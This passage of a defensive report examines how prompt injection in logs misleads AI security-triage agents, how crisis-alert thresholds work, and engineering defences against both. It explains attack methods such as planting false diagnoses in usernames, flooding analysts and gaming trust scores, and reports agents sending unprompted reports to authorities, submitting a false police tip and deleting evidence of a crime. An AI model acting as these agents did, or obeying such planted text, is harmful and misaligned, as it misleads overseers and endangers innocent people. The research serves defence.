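Tenet reported the attacks to all three platforms in June, two months before presenting them, and says everything fixable was fixed. It also says the platforms accept that they can't fix the remaining weakness themselves, because it comes from the customer's decision to let one agent both read outsiders' text and make changes.

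### What human approval catches and misses

Shah and Tenet recommend that a person approve an agent's changes. This would probably stop some of the worst actions, such as blocking the network gateway. Addington, who designed a system to limit what SOC agents can do, gives the example of isolating a domain controller, a server that handles logins for a whole Windows network. An experienced administrator probably wouldn't approve that without a good reason.

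Repairs that resemble routine maintenance are harder to judge.

| Proposed action | What could alert the approver | Why the approver might still agree |
|---|---|---|
| Block a network address | It belongs to the gateway or a business partner | Nothing indicates that hundreds of customers share it |
| Isolate a machine | The whole company depends on it | The alert names the wrong machine, but the evidence looks convincing |
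| Add a software source | Nobody has used it before | Its name resembles that of a genuine project |
| Return to an older version | The version has published security flaws | Undoing a recent update is a common way to fix a fault |
| Change a domain's settings | The new address is outside the company | A supposed security scan recommended the change |

In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, the most successful repair was returning to an older version. They think it worked best because it looked most like normal practice, which would also help it get past a human reviewer. They designed the repairs to look credible to reviewers, but no human reviewers took part, so the tests didn't measure how many repairs people would have approved.

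The approver's judgement also depends on what the agent shows them. According to *StateFence* (2026), poisoned evidence can change an agent's severity rating, its account of the incident and its response plan before it produces any final output. The approver may then read a consistent story based entirely on the same false record. In the social network example, the agent made the story more convincing by adding the exact version of the web server, which it had looked up itself and which wasn't in the attacker's text.

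An approver who saw only the summary would have read a plausible fault report. The original record was an error message about an unregistered user, with the attacker's diagnosis where the username should be, and seeing it would have given the approver good reason to be suspicious. Approval is therefore likely to work better if the request includes the raw evidence and shows which parts an outsider could have written.

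Frequent requests make careful checking less likely. Suppose a team receives 50 proposed repairs a day, and one in 5,000 is harmful. The team will see a harmful one about once every 100 days, after approving thousands of legitimate requests. An attacker can also time the attack for a busy period, or create one by flooding the monitor with alerts.

Approval takes time as well. In Tracebit's earlier tests, AI attackers took a critical action about eight minutes after the first alert, so a response that waits ten minutes for approval may come too late. A SOC could let its agent block addresses immediately and require approval only for changes to software or permissions. This is a reasonable compromise, since a wrong block is usually easier to undo than a back door, but the SOC could still cause its own denial of service if a false alert leads the agent to block legitimate addresses.

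Finally, an approver can reject only what the agent proposes, and a recommendation to do nothing doesn't normally need approval. Pandey and Bhujang found that hostile text could make GPT-4o mini recommend no action on a confirmed attack in up to 39% of cases.

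## False crisis alerts about people

Some monitors watch people instead of computers, looking for signs that someone may attack others or is at risk of suicide. An alert can lead to a text message to a parent or a visit from the police. Unlike a network block, which an administrator can lift in a minute, a police search can't be undone. The person under suspicion also writes most of the evidence, often in a conversation they think is private.

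### What chatbot companies pass on, and to whom

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation about violence can reach the police. Automated systems scan what users write and do, and trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context. Staff can dismiss the case, ban the account or refer the case for deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It keeps the criteria flexible because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, the weapon and the date in a chat.

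Warnings about suicide and self-harm usually go to family or friends. Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI Says It’s Scanning Users’ ChatGPT Conversations* that in August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. When OpenAI introduced parental controls that autumn, it was still working out when to call emergency services if someone's life was in danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

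| Warning sign | Who reviews it | Who may be told |
|---|---|---|
| Adult ChatGPT user may be at risk of suicide | Trained reviewers | A trusted contact, if the user has named one |
| Teenage ChatGPT user may be at risk of serious self-harm | A small team of specially trained reviewers | The linked parent or guardian |
| OpenAI bans a teenager's account over violence | The same team | The linked parent or guardian |
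| ChatGPT user may attack others | Trained reviewers, then investigators | Police |
| Claude user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm | Nobody, because a banner appears automatically | Only the user |
| Claude user threatens others | Human reviewers, according to a Florida arrest report | Police or the FBI |

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes the rules for adults. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system later finds a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact. Reviewers then read the conversation, and if they agree, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way. The message contains no chat details and warns that the system may have misread the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour, according to Kumari's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted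 Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*.

OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that alerts are on by default once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, but that either can unlink them. Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* reports that Meta has also announced alerts for parents whose children discuss self-harm with its chatbot.

Anthropic's monitor for self-harm is less intrusive. A small model scans conversations on Claude.ai and shows a banner with helplines when it finds a possible risk. Anthropic acknowledges that the model also flags fictional scenes about suicide. A novelist who sees the banner can ignore it, so a false alarm does little harm. For threats, Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. That standard does not mention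 imminence or credibility, so as written it is broader than OpenAI's.

### How sure a monitor should be before it raises an alert

A monitor can't wait for certainty. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Raising an alert costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, because the alert is false with probability 1 − *p*. Staying silent costs *p* × C_FN. The alert is the cheaper choice when

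(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for sending an alert is a 1/101 probability of a real crisis, or about 1%. Among cases right at the threshold, about 99 of every 100 alerts would be false, but sending them would still be the right decision by this calculation.

Such a low threshold makes a false alarm easy to provoke. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 comes from a dangerous person. To raise the probability that the writer is dangerous to 1%, a message has to be about 1,000 times as common among dangerous people as among everyone else. To raise it to 50%, the message would have to be about 100,000 times as common. Anyone can type an explicit threat with a named target, and that could plausibly be enough to raise the probability to 1%.

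The threshold should also depend on the response. Suppose a missed crisis does 10,000 units of harm, while a false alarm does 1 unit if it only shows a banner, 100 if it sends a worrying message to a relative and 1,000 if it brings the police. If all three responses prevented harm equally well, the thresholds would be about 0.01%, 1% and 9%, which is a good reason to show banners freely and involve the police rarely.

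The formula holds only if an alert always prevents the harm. If an alert works only one time in ten, it saves a tenth of C_FN on average, and the 1% threshold rises to about 9%. Fewer alerts are therefore justified when the response is slow or clumsy.

Even within one company, people disagree about how to weigh the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed threats. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a meeting about ten difficult cases. Investigators wanted to refer many more users to the police, while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI has said that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. But families of shooting victims have sued the company over a warning it didn't pass on. If a company expects to pay for missed threats while other people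 suffer most of the harm from false alarms, it has a reason to set its threshold for reporting users too low.

### Threats that reached the police, and one that didn't

OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's summary. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, at least 25 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome, so nobody outside the company can calculate the precision of its referrals. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data on the second half of 2026.

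The publicly known individual cases are a poor sample, because news outlets report arrests and shootings but usually not quiet visits. Most of the cases below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

| Place and date of the messages | What the user reportedly wrote | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, by June 2025 | Descriptions of gun violence, to ChatGPT | OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. The user killed eight people in February 2026. |
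| Florida, March 2026 | A message to ChatGPT about killing an ex-girlfriend | Guilty plea and eight years' probation |
| San Antonio, August 2026 | Queries to an Anthropic chatbot about shooting at a nearby school | Arrest on a felony charge |
| San Francisco, August 2026 | A threat to Anthropic's chief executive, and a claim to have bought a rifle | Anthropic told the police, who made no arrest |
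| Lee County, Florida, September 2026 | A threat to attack the sheriff's office, then a mention of a new gun | Felony charge |
| Namyangju, South Korea, November 2026 | A threat to bomb Anthropic's headquarters | Police searched a flat and found no explosives |

The South Korean case is the clearest false alarm. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reports that a man in his 40s, angry at Claude's answers, wrote the threat on 24 November. Anthropic told the FBI, which asked the South Korean police for help, and the police traced the man through his network address. Officers searched his home on 2 December while a tactical unit stood by. He told them he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke. The police found no danger and didn't book him, but were still considering whether he could face charges.

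The message did contain a bomb threat, so a more accurate classifier would have flagged it too. A reviewer had to judge whether an angry man on another continent meant what he wrote, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'* notes that Anthropic hasn't explained the criteria it used. The search came eight days after the message, which might have been too late if the threat had been real.

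Criminal charges don't prove that the other alerts were right either. The Florida law makes the written threat itself a crime, so a conviction doesn't show that an attack would have followed.

The Tumbler Ridge case shows how much harm a miss can do. OpenAI's monitor had flagged the user, and several employees wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The failure was therefore in the decision about escalation, not in the software. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, later testified that the company had not seen the credible and imminent planning that its threshold required. OpenAI says it would refer the same account today, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised.

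But outcomes alone are a poor guide to whether a threshold is right. OpenAI also chose not to report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting up his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as employees know, he has not hurt anyone. Under the 1% threshold, reporting him would have been right even if 98 of 100 such teenagers never hurt anyone.

### Alerts that never reach a parent or friend

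Tests suggest that alerts about teenagers often fail to arrive. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers in autumn 2026. Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?* reports that the non-profit tried more than 4,000 prompts and that no parent received an alert within an hour, despite explicit statements that the user was in crisis. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts from 450 prompts about safety. The reports are consistent if the two alerts took longer than an hour.

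OpenAI disputes the findings. Many of the 450 prompts may not have called for an alert, so the two alerts can't be read as a detection rate of 0.4%. The lack of alerts after explicit disclosures is harder to dismiss, although the test doesn't show whether the software missed the disclosures or a reviewer decided against sending alerts.

Alerts about adults may usually be missing because nobody set them up. NPR (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. When its reporters looked for the trusted-contact feature, they found that the app hadn't told existing users or a new user about it, and ChatGPT at first suggested the reporters were thinking of another product. The feature also didn't work in voice conversations. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave NPR no numbers.

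### School software and cameras that look for weapons

Schools used automated monitoring before chatbot companies did. Programs such as Gaggle scan what pupils write on school accounts and alert staff to signs of violence or self-harm. In 2025, the Associated Press analysed records from Lawrence, Kansas, and found that Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms about homework. Precision of about one-third is high relative to the cost threshold, but whether it is good enough depends on how the school handles the false alerts.

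The same investigation described a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose offensive joke in an online chat set off her school's software. Police arrested her the same morning, and according to her mother, she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. A quick conversation with the girl could have shown that she was joking.

Weapon-detection systems look for guns in security camera images. In October 2025, one made by Omnilert mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal hadn't seen the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the 16-year-old student.

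Omnilert's system also missed a real gun in January 2025, when a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student. The cameras were too badly placed for the software to detect the weapon. An attacker may be able to avoid detection just by keeping the gun in a bag.

Two months after the Kenwood incident, a Florida school went into lockdown because a system from another company, ZeroEyes, had flagged a clarinet as a gun. Trained ZeroEyes staff check each image before the company sends an alert, so a person had made the same mistake as the software. The company denied making a mistake, saying the student had held the clarinet like a rifle. If the student was playing a prank, this is the closest of these cases to a deliberately provoked alert, but nobody has shown that the student meant to set off the system.

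### Who could provoke or hide an alert on purpose

None of these cases involved someone using a crisis monitor to send the police to another person, and no such attack on a chatbot's monitor appears to be on record. In swatting, a caller reports an invented emergency so that armed police go to a victim's home. A false report made through a chatbot's monitor could be more credible than a swatter's call, because it would come from a large company and include a written record.

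The easiest false alerts for users to trigger are about themselves, which they might do out of anger, as a joke or to see what happens. Users can also hide real danger by presenting a plan as fiction, moving to a model that runs on their own computer or spreading the plan over several conversations. OpenAI looks for patterns across conversations partly to catch plans spread out in this way. A teenager can avoid parental alerts by unlinking their account from their parent's, but the parent receives a notice that the accounts were unlinked.

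Someone using another person's account could do more harm. A classmate with a stolen password, or a former partner at a shared computer, could forge evidence against the victim by typing a threat. It would appear under the victim's name and, on a shared computer, come from the victim's network address. ChatGPT's advance notice to the user gives little protection, since the impostor may be the one who reads it. A reviewer might notice an unfamiliar device or a sudden change in writing style. A trusted contact who phones the victim would probably clear up the mistake within minutes, which is another reason to prefer alerting one when time allows.

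Someone could cause a false crisis alert about another person without access to their account. Suppose they send a colleague a file containing a suicide note in the first person, and the colleague asks a chatbot to summarise it. A monitor that reads the whole conversation as one text could attribute the note to the colleague. A shared file could also hide a real warning sign by describing the rest of the conversation as part of a novel. Nobody seems to have tested either attack on a working crisis monitor. Recording which words the user typed and which came from a file would help reviewers recognise the false alerts, but it would not settle every case, because people in distress also paste in notes they wrote elsewhere.

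Automatic responses would make such attacks easier. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. An impostor could then temporarily lock someone out without convincing a reviewer. Account bans already produce many errors. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. These bans have many causes and don't measure the accuracy of crisis alerts, but they show why a right of appeal matters, although an appeal can't undo a police visit.

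### AI agents that contact the authorities themselves

In the cases so far, a company's staff decided whether to call the police. An AI agent with access to email or the web can contact the police without human involvement. Anthropic reported this behaviour in May 2025 in the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4. Fortune (2025) described it as whistleblowing.

In the system card's main example, Opus 4 worked for a fictional drug company and found planted documents showing that the company had falsified safety data from a clinical trial. Its instructions told it to act boldly in line with its values. It emailed American regulators and copied in a news organisation. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if an agent saw incomplete or misleading information, which is what an attacker would supply.

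Later tests have made the comparison more systematic, including two described in *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026). SnitchBench counts how often agents contact government authorities or the media after they see evidence of great harm. WhistleBench also varies the instructions, the moral framing, the difficulty of the task and the tools available. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) include coaching whistleblowers among the failures they found in frontier models. An agent that sends nothing itself may therefore still influence a person's report.

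These tests measure whether an agent is willing to report a crime. All the evidence is invented but is meant to be true within the scenario, so the tests don't show whether the agent could recognise a forgery. A useful extra test would include one record that contradicts the accusation and check whether the agent looks for it before emailing its report.

Agents can also raise false alarms when nobody has forged anything. In an Anthropic experiment, an agent called Claudius ran a vending-machine business. According to BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI*, it shut the business down after ten days without a sale, noticed that it was still paying a $2 fee, and wrote to the FBI about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The message never left the company, because staff controlled the agent's outgoing mail. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a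 test*, a team member recalls that a colleague also deceived Claudius, getting $200 out of it by inventing an earlier promise of a discount. An agent this easy to deceive might also believe a false accusation against someone.

One invented report did reach a police website. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions forbade logging in and entering personal data but not submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports Anthropic's view that the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

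The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. But The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that officials didn't explain why. A more detailed tip might have got through. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. A false tip that named a real person could have done considerable damage in that time.

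Agents can also suppress a real alarm. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested agents in a scenario where a company's chief executive orders its agent to delete messages. The messages show that an employee discovered fraud, planned to report it and came to violent harm. Some agents refused or tried to get help. Others deleted the messages, some after reasoning openly about the crime they were concealing. One reported that it had permanently deleted the evidence, including the employee's distress signal, to protect the firm from liability.

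## Designing and testing alerting that holds up under attack

The NCSC warns that language models may never reliably separate instructions they should follow from data they should only analyze. A dependable monitoring system therefore has to keep working when an attacker fools its triage model. Ordinary code around the model can limit what it reads, which verdicts it can change and what happens as a result of its output. Each of these measures has drawbacks, and most of the evidence for them comes from small tests outside working SOCs.

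### Recording who could have written each field

Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who could have written it. If every field in a log is labeled with its provenance, the monitor can treat a visitor's browser name differently from the server's own error code, and an analyst can see which words came from outside the system.

Pandey and Bhujang advise SOCs to keep the labels through to the analyst's screen and to make the model list the fields that support any "harmless" verdict. Ordinary code could then reject a verdict that depends only on fields an outsider can fill. They didn't test this advice, but their results suggest why code has to enforce the labels. When they told GPT-4o mini which fields to distrust, fewer attacks succeeded, but many still did. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the general reason that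 a model processes all its input in the same way and can't verify where any of it came from.

Labels help only if they are accurate. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a gate that hides risky tools from an AI agent unless the agent's records show that someone authorised their use. With reliable records, none of the planted instructions worked. When the attacker could forge the authorisation, 25% worked, the same share as with a simpler method that didn't consider risk.

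Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, surveyed defences that enforce security outside the model and found that none came with an adequate explanation of how to label data with its provenance. In one system, data that someone forgot to label counts as trusted. It is safer to treat unlabelled data as if it came from an outsider. Model-written summaries need labels too, because an attacker's log entry may have influenced them. The labels need continuing maintenance, since any new log source or parser can break them.

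Some designs also learn which sources to trust. Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, gives each source a trust score *τ* between 0 and 1 and updates it after every incident:

new *τ* = (1 − *η*)*τ* + *η* if the evidence proved good, or (1 − *η*)*τ* if it proved bad

Here *η* sets how fast the score changes. An attacker who controls one machine could raise its score by having it send accurate records for a while. With *η* = 0.1, nine good records in a row would raise the score from 0.5 to above a threshold of 0.8, and the attacker could then forge the tenth. Addington limits the damage by blocking the most dangerous actions whatever the score.

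### Replacing outsiders' text before the model reads it

A model can't follow an instruction that it never sees. Pasquini and colleagues, who tricked IT operations agents with false diagnoses in error logs, also built a defence called AIOpsShield that removes outsiders' text from telemetry. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield prepares a set of templates:

1. **Send a marker.** A program puts a unique, harmless string into every input it can find on the organisation's own application.
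2. **Find the marker.** It searches the logs, measurements and traces for the string. Every field that contains it is one that an outsider can write.
3. **Write templates.** A language model writes a pattern for each kind of affected record, separating the application's own words from the outsider's. Ordinary code checks that the pattern also works when random characters replace the marker.

When the agent later asks for telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's part of each matching record with a neutral placeholder. For example, a username that contains a false diagnosis becomes "User#12". The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still tell when one user caused a hundred errors. The original records stay in storage for human investigators.

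Pasquini and colleagues generated 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel application and 132 for the online shop. With the templates in place, none of their attacks succeeded, compared with 90% without the defence. The test favoured the defence, because the same crawler and fuzzer (a program that tries many inputs) found the fields for both the attack and the defence. An attacker with a different tool might find a field that the templates don't cover.

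The agent performed almost as well without the outsiders' text. Across 12 technical faults, with three attempts at each, it succeeded 18 times without AIOpsShield and 17 times with it. But it never solved five of the faults with or without AIOpsShield, so only the other seven could show whether AIOpsShield hurt performance.

AIOpsShield also lets a record through unchanged if it matches no template, which could happen after a software update adds a new error message. A more cautious version would hold such records back until someone wrote a template for them.

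The larger problem for a SOC is that text written by outsiders is often the evidence. A web address containing database commands shows that someone attempted SQL injection, and replacing it with "Address#16" would hide the attempt. A SOC could run fixed rules on the original text first and give the model only their findings, such as "address contains a database command" or "browser name is 400 characters long". But the model could then no longer interpret text that nobody anticipated, which is its main advantage over those rules. It would have almost nothing left to read in phishing emails and suspicious scripts. Pasquini and colleagues have not tested AIOpsShield on a SOC agent.

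### Setting a minimum severity

Some alerts are too serious for a model to close. For these, fixed rules can set a minimum severity, and the monitor uses whichever is higher:

final severity = max(minimum set by the rules, severity chosen by the model)

Suppose a rule rates any new administrator account as "high", and the system keeps the higher of the rule's rating and the model's. The model can then raise the rating to "critical" or add an explanation, but it can't lower the rating or close the alert, even if hostile text in the log manipulates its output. Pandey and Bhujang similarly recommend treating a model's output as advice when a detection is severe.

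However, every false alarm from these rules reaches an analyst. If a team can investigate 200 alerts a day and the rules produce 50, it still has time for 150 others. If they produce 300, the triage model can no longer reduce the queue to a manageable size. Minimum severities therefore suit a few precise rules. Even then, an attacker who knows the rules can flood the team with matching events.

A minimum severity also has no effect if an exception stops the rule from firing. *The Exclusion Ratchet* covers nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. The maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Of the exceptions based on a file's location or name, 64.1% would apply to any unprivileged program with the right file name, so an attacker could use one of these to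 avoid the alert.

The exceptions lasted just as long when a rule was the collection's only protection against a technique, which suggests that nobody was reviewing the dangerous ones first. A SOC's private exceptions may differ from SigmaHQ's. Giving each exception an expiry date would at least force someone to reconsider it, and SOCs should first review the ones that any program can satisfy.

### Treating no verdict as a separate outcome

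A monitor needs a separate outcome for items on which the model gave no verdict. Ordinary code should assign this outcome whenever an answer is missing, late, malformed or based on shortened input, and should record the reason. For example, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant for a university SOC whose software stops any investigation that exceeds its time limit and reports it as failed. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) describes a design for controlling an agent's actions that has a separate named refusal for each kind of failure, such as data from an unknown source.

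Recording why the model failed to assess an item helps a SOC recognise an attack. If refusals double while timeouts stay level, planted text is a more likely cause than an overloaded server. The main drawback is that these items need a second check.

### Grouping alerts without discarding evidence

During a flood, a monitor can show thousands of similar alerts as one entry, but this could hide a real attack in the group. To reduce this risk, the monitor should store every alert, limit only what analysts see, and group alerts by fields that the system itself supplies.

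Suppose one address requests 10,000 pages and only one of them exists. The monitor should group the requests by response code, so that the successful request appears separately from the 9,999 errors. It should not also group them by browser name, because an attacker could then create 10,000 groups by changing the name with every request.

Grouping helps less when decoys come from many addresses, but a SOC can also limit how much time analysts spend on any one rule. In the earlier example, a team with time for 200 alerts received 150 ordinary ones and 1,000 decoys, and could expect to find only about one of the five real attacks. Suppose all the decoys trigger the same rule and the real attacks trigger others. If the team investigates at most 50 alerts from any one rule, it can investigate all 150 ordinary alerts and find all five attacks.

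The limit has a weakness. If the real attack triggers the same rule as the decoys, its chance of being investigated falls from about 17% to 5%. The team could vary the limits unpredictably, or look first at alerts in the flooded group that involve important machines.

Grouping can also make a team's figures look too good. Ndichu and colleagues define the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts that nobody has made a decision on. If an analyst reads one alert and closes a group of 10,000, the SOC should not count the other 9,999 as investigated.

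### Controlling automatic actions

If a monitor can block addresses or isolate machines, it needs another check between the model's decision and the action. Nguyen's defence, provenance-bound actuator gating, requires every detail of a privileged action to come from a trusted field. Details that appear only in the model's reasoning don't count, because an attacker's text may have put them there. For example, an attacker can't get the network gateway blocked just by writing its address in a browser name.

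Log text hijacked the undefended system in three of eight scenarios and the fully defended system in none. Eight scenarios are too few to show how reliable the defence is, because a defence that failed 31% of the time would still pass eight independent tests about one time in 20.

A monitor can take the wrong action even when it relies on a trusted field. For example, it might block an accurately recorded address that many legitimate users share. Monitors therefore also need rules about what they may do to each target.

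Addington describes such rules in a design called Agent-Lock. The agent proposes an action, and fixed rules allow it, block it or refer it to a person. The rules never let the agent isolate a domain controller or any other machine of the highest importance, whatever the logs contain. They also treat any machine missing from the inventory as highly important. If the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute, a person has to step in.

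Addington tested Agent-Lock with a GPT-4 agent on 50 synthetic incidents, running each five times. On incidents with planted instructions or forged evidence, the agent took a harmful action 22% of the time without Agent-Lock's rules and never with them. Requiring the agent to describe its actions in a fixed format, with no further checks, only reduced the rate to 18%. The full rules lowered the rate of correct responses to real threats from 98% to 94%. They added 54 milliseconds to a decision that took the model several seconds. The experiment tested the rules for single actions but not those for sequences of actions. The guarantee for critical machines holds only if the inventory is accurate.

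More flexible rules can have much greater drawbacks. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds similar products, tested Progent, a gate that uses a language model to write and update its rules during each task. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, to run the agent and write the rules. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

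Action gating also doesn't prevent misleading text. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a poisoned document can still produce a false summary, because the gate doesn't check summary writing. Attacks that suppress alerts usually work this way, so action gating can't replace minimum severities or human review.

### One signal for an alert, several for drastic action

A monitor can also compare two independent sensors, such as a triage model that reads web logs and a program that measures how much data leaves the network. Suppose attempts to fool the first sensor succeed 30% of the time, and attempts to fool the second succeed 10% of the time. For simplicity, assume these rates apply both to causing a false alarm and to hiding a real attack.

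If the monitor raises an alert only when both sensors agree, the attacker has to fool both to cause a false alarm:

0.3 × 0.1 = 3%

To hide an attack, however, the attacker now has to fool only one of them:

1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 37%

If either sensor can raise an alert alone, the two figures change places.

| When the monitor raises an alert | Attempts to cause a false alarm that succeed | Attempts to hide an attack that succeed |
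|---|---|---|
| The first sensor warns | 30% | 30% |
| The second sensor warns | 10% | 10% |
| Both warn | 3% | 37% |
| Either warns | 37% | 3% |

No choice in the table is best for every purpose. Adding a third independent sensor that the attacker fools 20% of the time, and taking a majority vote, would make both rates 9.8%, hardly better than the second sensor alone.

A monitor can instead use a different rule for each response. One warning should be enough for an alert, because a missed attack usually does more harm than wasting a few minutes of an analyst's time. Drastic action, such as shutting down a server, should require several warnings. An attacker could then cause a false alert in 37% of attempts but a shutdown in only 3%. An attacker who stops one sensor from giving a warning can prevent the automatic shutdown, but an analyst will still see the alert.

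The calculation assumes that fooling one sensor doesn't make it easier to fool the other. If both read the same browser name, one text might fool both. In the worst case, every text that fools the second sensor also fools the first, and the 3% in the table becomes 10%. A second language model that is given the first one's verdict isn't independent either, because it may repeat it. The best second sensor relies on something the attacker can't easily write, such as the database's own record of what it sent.

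Repeated attempts weaken the protection further. If each attempt has a 3% chance of causing a wrongful shutdown, 20 independent attempts have about a 46% chance of causing at least one. Designers should therefore limit how often the monitor can act, and prefer actions that an administrator can quickly undo.

### What human reviewers need

A person can be one of the sensors, but only if they reach their own judgement. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured how much an AI's verdict influences professional analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent tested. The 167 analysts each classified 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and reasons, and a control group of 52 worked without AI. The other 59 didn't see the verdicts but received their emails in an order based on them.

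The agent had classified all the emails correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and adding plausible reasons. The table compares analysts who saw the verdicts with the control group.

| Email and agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Saw the verdict | Worked without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
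| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows were statistically significant. The analysts didn't simply accept the agent's accusations, but a false all-clear made them almost three times as likely to miss an attack. Liu and Gao saw the same pattern in language models. Each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email, so the 46% represents about 26 people.

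Bono concludes that analysts needn't review the emails the agent clears, because they would usually agree with it. Skipping this review is a sensible way to save time when the agent's mistakes are accidental and rare. But when an attacker can cause the mistakes, the same tendency to agree makes an analyst who sees the verdict first a weak safeguard. The control group caught 83% of these attacks, so the information needed to spot them was available.

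One remedy is to have analysts decide before they see the model's verdict. According to the research that Liu and Gao review, this makes people rely less on wrong recommendations. Explanations help if checking them is easier than doing the task alone, but they can also increase over-reliance.

Reviewing every closed alert this way would take as long as working without a triage model, so a SOC can only check a sample. A random sample will rarely include a real attack. If the model closes 4,900 alerts a day and one of them is about a real attack, analysts who check 100 have about a 2% chance of seeing it. They would do better to focus on alerts where an outsider's text contributed to the "harmless" verdict.

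Reviewers also need evidence they can check quickly. Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months in a university SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts, and built an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports. In a four-month trial, analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases. The researchers found that analysts adopted it mainly because they could verify its work, partly from screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The assistant could only read data, so a manipulated investigation could waste time but not change systems.

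A reused report may still be wrong, and the study didn't test whether analysts would notice a manipulated one. Analysts who had adapted the assistant to their own habits became more comfortable trusting it, which could make them less likely to notice a manipulated report.

Disagreeing with the model should take no more effort than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting took extra work. If an analyst can approve a repair with one click but has to write an explanation to reject it, some harmful repairs will probably get through.

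All of these measures work less well when analysts have too many requests to review. An analyst with 48 approval requests in an eight-hour shift has ten minutes for each, but a flood of 480 leaves one minute, which is too short to search several systems for contrary evidence. Time pressure may also make people rely more on automation, though *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites studies with opposite results. The monitor should limit the number of requests per analyst and leave the rest pending instead of approving them automatically.

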